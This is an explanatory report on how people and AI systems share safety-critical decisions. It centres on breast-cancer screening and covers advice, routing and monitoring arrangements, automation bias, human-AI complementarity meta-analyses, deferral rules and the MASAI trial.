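# How people and AI systems share safety-critical decisions

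## What it means for people and AI to share a safety decision

Hospitals, transport operators, software companies and AI developers let AI systems take part in decisions where a mistake can injure people or cause irreversible damage. Usually a person also takes part, by checking the system's answer, overruling it, or approving its proposed action. This report calls that person the reviewer, whether they are a radiologist, a pilot or an engineer. AI assistance is anything the system shows the reviewer to help them make the judgement, such as a piece of evidence, a critique, a verdict or a confidence score. Psychologists have studied how to divide this kind of work between people and machines since at least 1951, when the machines were autopilots and telephone exchanges.

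*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, points out that the riskier the setting, the more readily people settle on the rule that a human makes the final decision. The rule doesn't specify what the human has to do, so having the final say can mean studying a case from scratch or clicking a button four hundred times a day.

One safety decision that people and AI can share is whether to recall a woman for further tests after a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast usually taken when she has no symptoms. A missed tumour continues to grow, while a needless recall causes anxiety and sometimes leads to an invasive procedure. Many programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to interpret each image independently, and sometimes a consensus conference as well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in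 population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images to read each week, most of them showing no sign of cancer. AI can take part in this work in at least five ways.

### Five arrangements for one mammogram

One way to share a safety decision is for the AI to advise and a person to decide. In mammography screening, the software marks suspicious regions and attaches a score, and the radiologist looks at both the image and the marks before deciding. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each image, the detection rate was 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The radiologist has to take the marks seriously and also keep searching the unmarked parts of the image, and each task can make the other harder.

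**Routing.** The AI decides most cases and passes some on. In the full version the software clears the images it scores as low-risk, no radiologist ever opens them, and people read the rest. The reviewers get the hard cases all day, and the organisation accepts some errors that no reviewer will have a chance to correct. In one retrospective cohort, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the newer version of a model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which surface between two screening rounds. (Some interval cancers are invisible at the time of screening, so better software would not close the whole gap.)

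With **approval**, the AI proposes an action and carries it out only after a person agrees. Suppose the software drafts a recall letter and proposes a biopsy slot, then sends the letter and books the slot when the radiologist clicks a button. Amazon reportedly does something similar, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The reviewer has to check the two-hundredth proposal as carefully as the first, even though nearly all the others were fine.

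In **monitoring**, the AI acts while a person watches. The letters go out automatically, and the radiologist watches them with a stop button within reach. The radiologist has to stay alert even though the process seldom needs anyone, and when it suddenly does, understand it well enough to step in. People can do this badly. In a Volvo Cars experiment described in the Straits Times column, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

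In **checking**, a person makes a decision and the AI checks it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the software's risk score passed a set limit, the case went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Checking saves the radiologists no reading, because they must still read every examination in full without the AI's help. They must also be willing to reopen a case they had closed.

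What happens if the person does nothing shows which arrangement a workflow uses in practice. Under advice and approval, nothing happens. Under monitoring, the AI's action goes ahead, and under routing, its answer stands for every case it kept. Under checking, the radiologists' decision stands unless the software flags the case. Real workflows mix these arrangements. For example, the Swedish MASAI trial combined routing with advice, using software to choose between one reader and two, while a person still read every examination.

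### Terms for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a woman back for more tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. It can also lead them to miss what the system did not flag, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour because the software left it unmarked. The second error is easier to overlook in an audit because there is no bad advice on file.

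Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong and the person would otherwise have been right. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe a case that probably qualifies. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI's answer when it is right and the person is wrong. Their closest example is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit.

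The word "otherwise" in that definition excludes errors the person would have made alone. If a radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway, agreeing with software that also missed it is not over-reliance, and more scepticism towards the software would not have helped the patient. Counting cases of over-reliance therefore requires some evidence of what the reviewer would have decided without the software.

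Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If calibrated software gives each of 100 women an 80% chance of cancer, about 80 of them should have it. But a calibrated system can still be useless. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, software that gives every woman a 0.6% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which women to recall.

Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous or positive cases that a check catches. In one reader study that *ESR Essentials* cites, AI support raised it from 83% to 86%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags, and in the same study it fell from 23% to 21%. False alarm rates in screening can be far lower. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 1.5% for the Swedish trial, with or without AI. Whoever sets the score at which software raises a flag trades sensitivity against false alarms,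 because a lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women.

### Fitts's list and Bainbridge's ironies

An early and much-cited attempt to divide work between people and machines came from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which Fitts produced with nine other psychologists, advised the American aviation authorities on what people should do in the future system and included a list as part of its answer.

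| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
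| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts limited the comparison to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. Software that reads mammograms now perceives patterns, and it learns to do so from many examples, a process close to what the list means by inductive reasoning. Anyone who divides work by such a list has to redo the division whenever the machines improve.

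Fitts's claims about monitoring have aged better. People who sit through long periods of inactivity grow bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. Even if an alarm wakes a monitor in time, the monitor cannot decide sensibly without knowing what the traffic was doing in the preceding minutes. He concluded that people should have active jobs and that machines should monitor them, which is the checking arrangement. For instance, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. He also worried that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose their manual skill. The evidence was thin in places. Fitts cited Mackworth's experiments on keeping watch, but he listed the claim about monitoring as a hypothesis for others to test, and the chairman of the sponsoring committee said in the foreword that readers might dispute it.

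Designers in industry traditionally did the opposite of this advice, automating the process and leaving an operator to watch it. Bainbridge (1983) worked out the consequences in *Ironies of Automation*, mainly for process plants.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that weren't chosen to suit a person. The two most important are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

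Taking over requires skill, and skill decays without use. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the automation fails. Taking over then calls for more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the process. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of their former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act as soon as the automation fails has no time to do this.

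Bainbridge also drew on Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

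The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operators, faster and with more variables, yet it asks the operators to check them. They cannot follow the calculations in real time, so they can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. If it does not, rejecting it means trusting their own judgement over a system that was installed because their judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Her last irony was that the systems that fail least may need the greatest investment in training, because they give operators the least practice.

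This argument rests mostly on reasoning, supported by a modest number of studies, and it does not apply equally to all five arrangements. It applies fully to monitoring, but less to a radiologist who reads every image and also sees the AI's marks, because the radiologist is still reading images. The claim that the task is impossible also assumes that the computer is better on every kind of case. If the person and the software make mistakes on different cases, a reviewer who is worse on average can still catch errors, so the value of the review depends largely on how much their errors overlap.

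Like other critics of Fitts's list, Bainbridge also argued that giving people and machines the tasks each does best does not settle how they will work together or how the person stays competent, since taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

### Misuse, disuse and the present evidence

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley sorted these failures into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on people's performance, so that the operator's role is a by-product. This is Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks, and Parasuraman and Riley thought abuse could promote both misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe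 and colleagues, 2001) kept the terms misuse and disuse, defining them as over-reliance and under-use.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the danger is. Suppose that 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, and that software flags 90% of the women who have cancer and 10% of those who do not. It flags 54 women with cancer and 994 without, so only about one flag in nineteen is correct. A radiologist who learns to dismiss the flags is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually dismiss one for a woman who has cancer.

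Automation bias also occurs with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with government-nominated advisers from over 30 countries, cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The report concludes that the evidence for generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. In the experiment it highlights, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

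Annotation is very different from cancer screening, so the experiment does not establish how large the bias is in a clinic. Bengio and colleagues say that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. Designers may therefore be able to reduce the bias, since the interface partly determines how much effort it takes to disagree. Bengio and colleagues also cite early clinical evidence of the skill loss that Fitts and Bainbridge feared.

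Someone who designs or audits such a workflow faces these questions in roughly this order. The first is whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, since otherwise there may be no reason to pair them. The next are which cases go to a person, what the AI shows that person, and whether the person forms a view before seeing it. The workflow then has to keep people attentive and skilled over months in which little goes wrong. An AI agent that takes actions needs a rule about which of them wait for approval, and reviewers need AI help of their own where the work is too hard for people to judge unaided. The organisation also has to give reviewers the authority to say no and settle who answers for the outcome. Testing should begin before the workflow goes live and continue while it runs, since any of the earlier choices may turn out to be wrong.

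## Checking whether a person and an AI together beat either alone

A hospital that adds AI to a safety decision usually compares the result with what its staff managed before. If the radiologists find more cancers with the software than without it, the project looks like a success. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this human augmentation: the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Augmentation leaves open whether the software would have done better still with nobody checking it. Complementarity is a harder standard, which the pair meets only by doing better than whichever of the two is better alone. (Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy.)

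Augmentation is a sensible target where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the organisation could hand the decision to the software, it needs complementarity, because otherwise it may be paying for a reviewer who makes the decisions worse. This comparison is missing from the popular view that a human "in the loop" automatically brings oversight and better performance. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises online claims of this kind as common enough to dominate AI-generated search summaries.

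### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Those papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments. Many tested several set-ups or used several measures, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

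An effect size puts results measured in different units on one scale. The effect size used here, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around the average), with a correction for small samples. If reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
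|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two, all experiments | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The AI usually helped the person, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows, which matter most to a designer, show that pairs did better than the person alone when the person was the stronger party, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

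In one set of experiments, people working with an AI beat either alone on one task but not on another. The researchers kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer over the AI's, but their meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis.

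The effect also depended on the kind of task. It was negative (g = -0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most safety decisions, and positive (g = +0.19) when they created something open-ended, such as text or an image. The positive estimate drew on only 34 effect sizes, and its interval included zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

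These averages are a poor guide to any particular workflow, because the results varied enormously and the analysis explains only part of the variation. The participants included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks, and the researchers mostly scored them on overall accuracy. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the evidence is about advice and has little bearing on checking or monitoring. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The loss may also depend on when the studies appeared, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23.

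Another objection is that the participants never had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 told participants, in at least some conditions, whether their answers were right. Where participants got both explanations and this feedback, g against the better party was +0.30, with an interval from -0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, it was -0.31, with an interval that excluded zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. Even if feedback helps, it often comes late in safety-critical work. A radiologist who misses a woman's tumour may not find out until the next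 screening round, if at all.

### Whether language models changed the result

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The same team has since built an automated successor for generative AI, which uses AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = -0.35, 95% interval -0.52 to -0.18). That interval overlaps the one from 2024, so the figures don't show that the shortfall has grown.

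Only 54 of the 451 experiments allowed a comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, because the rest did not measure the AI alone. Eight of those 54 were outliers, and without them the figure shrinks to -0.20. An AI-run pipeline can also misread papers. When the team had a second AI, from a different developer, recheck a sample of 30 papers at each stage, it agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those from full texts. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the human checks were small and the team did them itself. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so the models studied are older than those now in use.

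Pairs came closer to outperforming either the person or the AI alone when the two handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. There is separate evidence on routing, which assigns each case to either the person or the AI.

The few medical studies of language models suggest the same conclusion, but with less certainty. In a trial published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, but newer work has not overturned the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional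 resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. On combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, clinicians with a model scored 4.88 percentage points higher than clinicians without one. That figure comes from two studies, and the predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41, which is too wide for a hospital to plan around.

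### How a pair loses to its better member

To see how the losses arise, suppose a reviewer and an AI make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The reviewer alone is right 80% of the time and the AI alone 90%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on a case when the AI is wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Reviewer wrong** | 180 | 20 |

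The reviewer decides first, then sees the AI's answer and may change their mind. The two agree in 740 cases, including the 20 where both are wrong and nobody has a reason to look again because they agree. How well the pair does depends on the other 260 cases. The reviewer should switch to the AI's answer in 180 of them and keep their own in the other 80.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two rates. Relative AI reliance, or the switching rate, covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance, or the holding rate, covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person keeps their own answer. Failing to switch in the first kind of case is under-reliance,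 and failing to hold in the second is over-reliance.

Suppose this reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 70% of the 180 cases and keeps their own in 50% of the 80. The pair then gets 720 + 126 + 40 = 886 decisions right, or 88.6%, compared with 80% for the reviewer alone. A hospital that looked only at augmentation would miss that the pair got 14 fewer decisions right than the AI alone, because the reviewer rejected 54 correct AI answers and corrected only 40 wrong ones.

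To beat the AI, the reviewer has to rescue more than 54 of the 80, a holding rate above 67.5%. Perfect judgement about whom to believe would take the pair to 98%. This reviewer has some judgement, since they accept good corrections more often than bad ones (70% against 50%). A reviewer with no judgement would give way equally often in both groups, and the pair would score between 80% and 90%.

The reviewer could also close the gap by switching more readily. At a switching rate of 80%, they would lose only 36 correct answers, and a holding rate just above 45% would be enough. But whatever makes people accept more good advice can also make them accept more bad advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a higher switching rate and a lower holding rate when explanations showed people similar examples than when explanations had no examples.

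Measured rates can differ greatly from the invented ones. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants who saw only the advice switched in only 29.6% of the cases where they should have switched, and held in 71.9% of the cases where they should have held. In a second group, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. That group's switching rate was higher, at 38.9%, while its holding rate, at 69.5%, was not significantly different. Neither group achieved complementarity. In the invented case, the two groups' rates would give scores of about 83% and 85%.

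People can be much worse at resisting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), when the AI was wrong, participants overrode its advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them. These rates include trials in which the person would also have been wrong alone, so they are not quite holding rates.

All of these calculations depend on error overlap, which is how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. Suppose the reviewer is also wrong in 60 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, instead of 20. Each is as accurate as before, but the reviewer can now correct at most 40 of the AI's errors. In another 140 cases, the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong, so the reviewer should switch to the AI's answer. If they switch 70% of the time, they reject 42 correct answers. The pair then cannot beat the AI alone, even if the reviewer keeps their own answer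 in all 40 cases where only the AI is wrong.

An organisation therefore cannot predict from the separate accuracy figures for a person and an AI whether the pair will beat either alone. It has to test the person and the AI on the same cases and record the person's answer before showing them the AI's. It can then count the four groups in the table and see whether the person too rarely switches to the AI's correct answers, too rarely keeps their own correct answers, or makes too many of the same mistakes as the AI.

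### The case for removing the reviewer

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) discusses whether an AI that performs at a superhuman level should simply operate alone. The case for letting it do so starts with the invented example, where removing the reviewer prevents 14 errors per 1,000 decisions. If those errors are missed tumours, some patients are harmed because the hospital kept a person in charge. The hospital also pays for the reviewer's time. It would need a good reason to accept this harm and expense, and "a human should have the final say" isn't a reason because it only restates the policy.

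Being more careful doesn't help either if the reviewer has no sign of which of the AI's answers are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without such a sign, the best policy is always to follow whichever party is better on average.

A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the AI's accuracy in the invented case rises to 95% while the reviewer's accuracy and two rates stay the same, the pair improves from 88.6% to 91.3%, but its shortfall against the AI grows from 1.4 points to 3.7. At that switching rate, even a holding rate of 100% would not close the gap.

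Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a more general version of this conclusion mathematically. They define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. If H is what the person knows and A is the AI's signal, what the AI can add is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

or the value of both together minus the value of what the person already had. From this they subtract a penalty for using the advice badly. When the penalty is larger than the added value, the advice makes the person's decisions worse.

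In the model, the penalty comes from double counting. For example, a doctor might see a worrying blood test, then a high risk score from an AI that used the same test, and treat the two as independent signs of disease. The harm depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, the pair does best at first, and the AI alone does best once it is good enough. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a stronger one makes the pair the best choice, and a still stronger one does best alone. With heavy overlap, the pair is never the best choice. If the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone ends up doing best in all three cases.

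The argument for removing the person assumes that people will not get better at using the AI's advice. In the same model, someone who combined that advice perfectly with their own information would never do worse than the AI alone, because v(A, H) cannot be smaller than v(A). They would do better whenever they knew something useful that the AI did not. The argument is therefore strongest where the person has no information of their own, or where an organisation has tried and failed to improve how people use the advice.

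### What a reviewer might still add

The most common reply is that an AI's test score covers only cases like those in the test. A new scanner, a rare disease or an unfamiliar kind of patient could push the AI's accuracy below the reviewer's. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested a version of this claim, using three difficult tasks with examples unlike the AI's training data. People with the AI did not outperform the AI alone. Three tasks with older systems cannot settle the question for every kind of unfamiliar case, but they show that unfamiliarity alone is not enough for a person to improve on the AI. The person also has to notice that the case is unusual and know what to do about it.

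Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. A referee who reviewed an early draft of the 2024 meta-analysis objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because of rare failures, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system (Nature Human Behaviour, *Peer Review Information*). The published version concedes that it may be worth keeping people who reduce rare but very serious errors, even where the AI is better on average.

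In the invented case, the reviewer makes 54 correct answers wrong and corrects 40 wrong ones. The pair therefore comes out ahead if the errors the reviewer corrects would have done, on average, more than 1.35 times as much harm as the errors the reviewer introduces. That could easily be true if the reviewer mostly catches missed cancers and the new errors are mostly unnecessary recalls, but it could just as easily be false. The referee gave an argument and no data, but a hospital can check it by sorting its own reviewers' corrected and introduced errors by how much harm each would do.

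An AI's measured accuracy can also mislead when someone chooses cases to fool it. A smuggler who learns how to pack a bag so that the scanning software clears it can pack every bag that way, making the software's 90% accuracy on ordinary luggage irrelevant. A person who looks at bags differently may catch what the software misses, provided the same trick does not fool both and the person has not got used to deferring to the software. This is a sound reason to want a check whose errors differ from the AI's. We cannot tell from the 2024 meta-analysis how well people provide such a check, because deliberate attempts to fool the AI were not among the factors it tested.

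Some decisions have no correct answer to score against. How many healthy women a screening programme should recall to find one more cancer is a question of value, and being more accurate than a radiologist does not qualify software to answer it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer, and cites evidence that AI advice can influence people's moral judgements even when it is inconsistent. Asking a person to decide therefore does not guarantee that the decision reflects their own values. Because the recall threshold is a question of value, people have a strong claim to set it, but once they have, whether a particular image shows a tumour is a factual question.

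Accountability is the argument for keeping a human reviewer that depends least on accuracy. Patients and courts may want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it, even if the reviewer adds nothing to performance. This is a claim about what an organisation owes people, so the experiments here can neither confirm nor refute it. They do show that keeping a reviewer may lead to more errors, with 14 extra per 1,000 decisions in the invented case. A hospital might avoid those errors by naming someone who answers for the software as a whole and can withdraw it, without asking that person to approve each result.

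## Deciding which cases go to a person

Routing, which researchers also call deferral or hybridization, sends only some cases to a human reviewer. In the earlier hypothetical example, the hospital would ideally send the reviewer only the 80 cases that the AI gets wrong and the reviewer gets right. Those cases are hard to identify before anyone knows the right answers.

### The routing rule

A case should go to a person when the expected cost of the AI's error is greater than the expected cost of the person's error plus the cost of the review. Let a be the AI's chance of being wrong on the case, h the person's chance of being wrong, C the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of the review. The rule is to send the case when

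aC > hC + r

or, dividing by C and rearranging, when a − h > r/C.

Suppose an organisation counts a wrong decision as a loss of 100 units and a review as a loss of 5. A review is then worthwhile only if the person's chance of being wrong is more than 5 percentage points lower than the AI's. If the AI is 80% sure and its confidence is calibrated, its chance of being wrong is 20%. The case should go to a reviewer who gets 10% of such cases wrong, but not to one who gets 18% wrong. The second reviewer is slightly better than the AI, but the review would add more loss than it prevents.

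An AI's uncertainty is not enough to justify sending a case to a person. If the AI has a 45% chance of being wrong about a blurred image and the radiologist has a 50% chance, sending the image to the radiologist costs money and makes an error more likely.

### Unequal costs and limited hours

A missed tumour usually does far more harm than a needless recall, so a screening programme needs a version of the rule with two costs. Let p be the software's estimate of the chance that a woman has cancer, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a needless recall. If the software clears her, the expected cost is pM. If it recalls her, the expected cost is (1 − p)F. A radiologist with sensitivity s and false alarm rate f has an expected cost of

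p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF + r

The radiologist should read the image when this is smaller than both of the software's costs. That happens when p lies between two limits:

lower limit = (fF + r) / (sM + fF)

upper limit = ((1 − f)F − r) / ((1 − s)M + (1 − f)F)

Below the lower limit the software clears the woman, and above the upper limit it recalls her without waiting for a reader. The table gives the limits for a radiologist who catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, with a penalty of 1 for each reading and 50 for each needless recall.

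| Cost of a missed cancer | Software clears below | Software recalls above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 10.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.016% | 1.2% |

If a missed cancer is no worse than a needless recall, the radiologist reads only the images that the software can't classify confidently. If a miss is 40 times as bad, the range of risks sent to the radiologist shifts down, and the software can clear a woman only when her risk is below about 1 in 640. In a programme where 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a typical woman's risk is above that limit, so a radiologist reads her image. A programme's choice of cut-offs implies a judgement about how bad each error is, even if the programme never writes that judgement down.

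Many organisations have a fixed number of review hours and no agreed price for one. They can divide the expected saving from reviewing each case by the minutes the review takes, then review cases from the largest result down until the hours run out. The saving on the last case that fits then serves as r. If hours are so short that r in the middle row of the table rises from 1 to 10, the software clears every woman whose risk is below 0.72%, which now includes the typical woman.

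If the number of hours for human review is fixed, the cut-off for sending a case to a person also depends on how many cases are in the queue. In a busy week, the AI decides some cases that would have gone to a person in a quiet week, although they are no less dangerous. To keep its risk level steady, an organisation has to be able to add review hours.

Data from Norway give a rough idea of how many cancers a cut-off could miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a sample of 13,896 past examinations that researchers had enriched with cancers. Software had scored each one from 1 to 10. Clearing everything that scored 1 to 5 would have removed 54% of the examinations and 39% of the false alarms. It would also have removed 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had detected (1.6%) and 74 of the 305 interval cancers (24%). Radiologists had not detected the interval cancers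 at screening, so clearing them would not have reduced the number of cancers found, but it would have removed any chance of a more alert or better-equipped reader finding them.

The same cut-off can also select different cases after the developer updates the software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 93.5% for the newer one. A hospital that keeps "score 10" as its rule after such an update has to check again which cases the rule lets through.

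### Two conditions, and learning to defer

Using the AI's confidence to decide which cases go to a person works only if that confidence is calibrated and, as with advice, the person and the AI tend to err on different cases. The rule multiplies the AI's chance of error by the harm an error would do, so it needs an accurate estimate of that chance. If the AI reports 95% confidence on cases it gets right 80% of the time, it will keep cases that are four times as risky as the rule assumes.

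The earlier example of software that gives every woman the same chance of cancer shows that calibration is not enough. The software's confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination.

A threshold on the AI's confidence leaves out the person's chance of error. Rejection learning has this weakness, because the AI passes on whatever it is unsure about, no matter who receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which developers train the AI on the decision-maker's record as well as on the right answers. The AI can then keep a case it is unsure about if the decision-maker usually gets such cases wrong, and pass on one it is fairly confident about if they nearly always get such cases right. In the paper's experiments, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning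 whatever share of cases the AI passed on, and the best versions outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary AI classifier. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training method that approaches the best combined rule for predicting and deferring as the data grow.

Learning to defer requires a record of how people decide every kind of case, including the kinds the AI will handle itself. Once routing starts, people see only the cases the AI passes on, so the record of how they decide the others goes out of date. The organisation therefore has to continue sending people some of the cases that the AI would otherwise handle.

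### Routing in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a cautious form of routing. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

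The researchers did not derive this cut-off from the consequences of errors. The program's scale puts roughly a tenth of examinations at each score, so the rule in effect sets how many examinations get a second reading. In the trial, however, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in January 2026, after at least two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table combines that result with the earlier figures. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears.

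| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings. To test whether this harmed patients, the researchers chose interval cancers as the main outcome and used a non-inferiority design, which aims to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a labour-saving change because a hospital might reasonably adopt one if patients do no worse.

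The margin in MASAI was 20%, so the rate of interval cancers with AI could be at most 1.2 times the rate without it. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the whole interval lies below 1.20, the trial narrowly met its standard. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Scimex's *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* presented the 12% difference as an established reduction, but an expert panel describes it as non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

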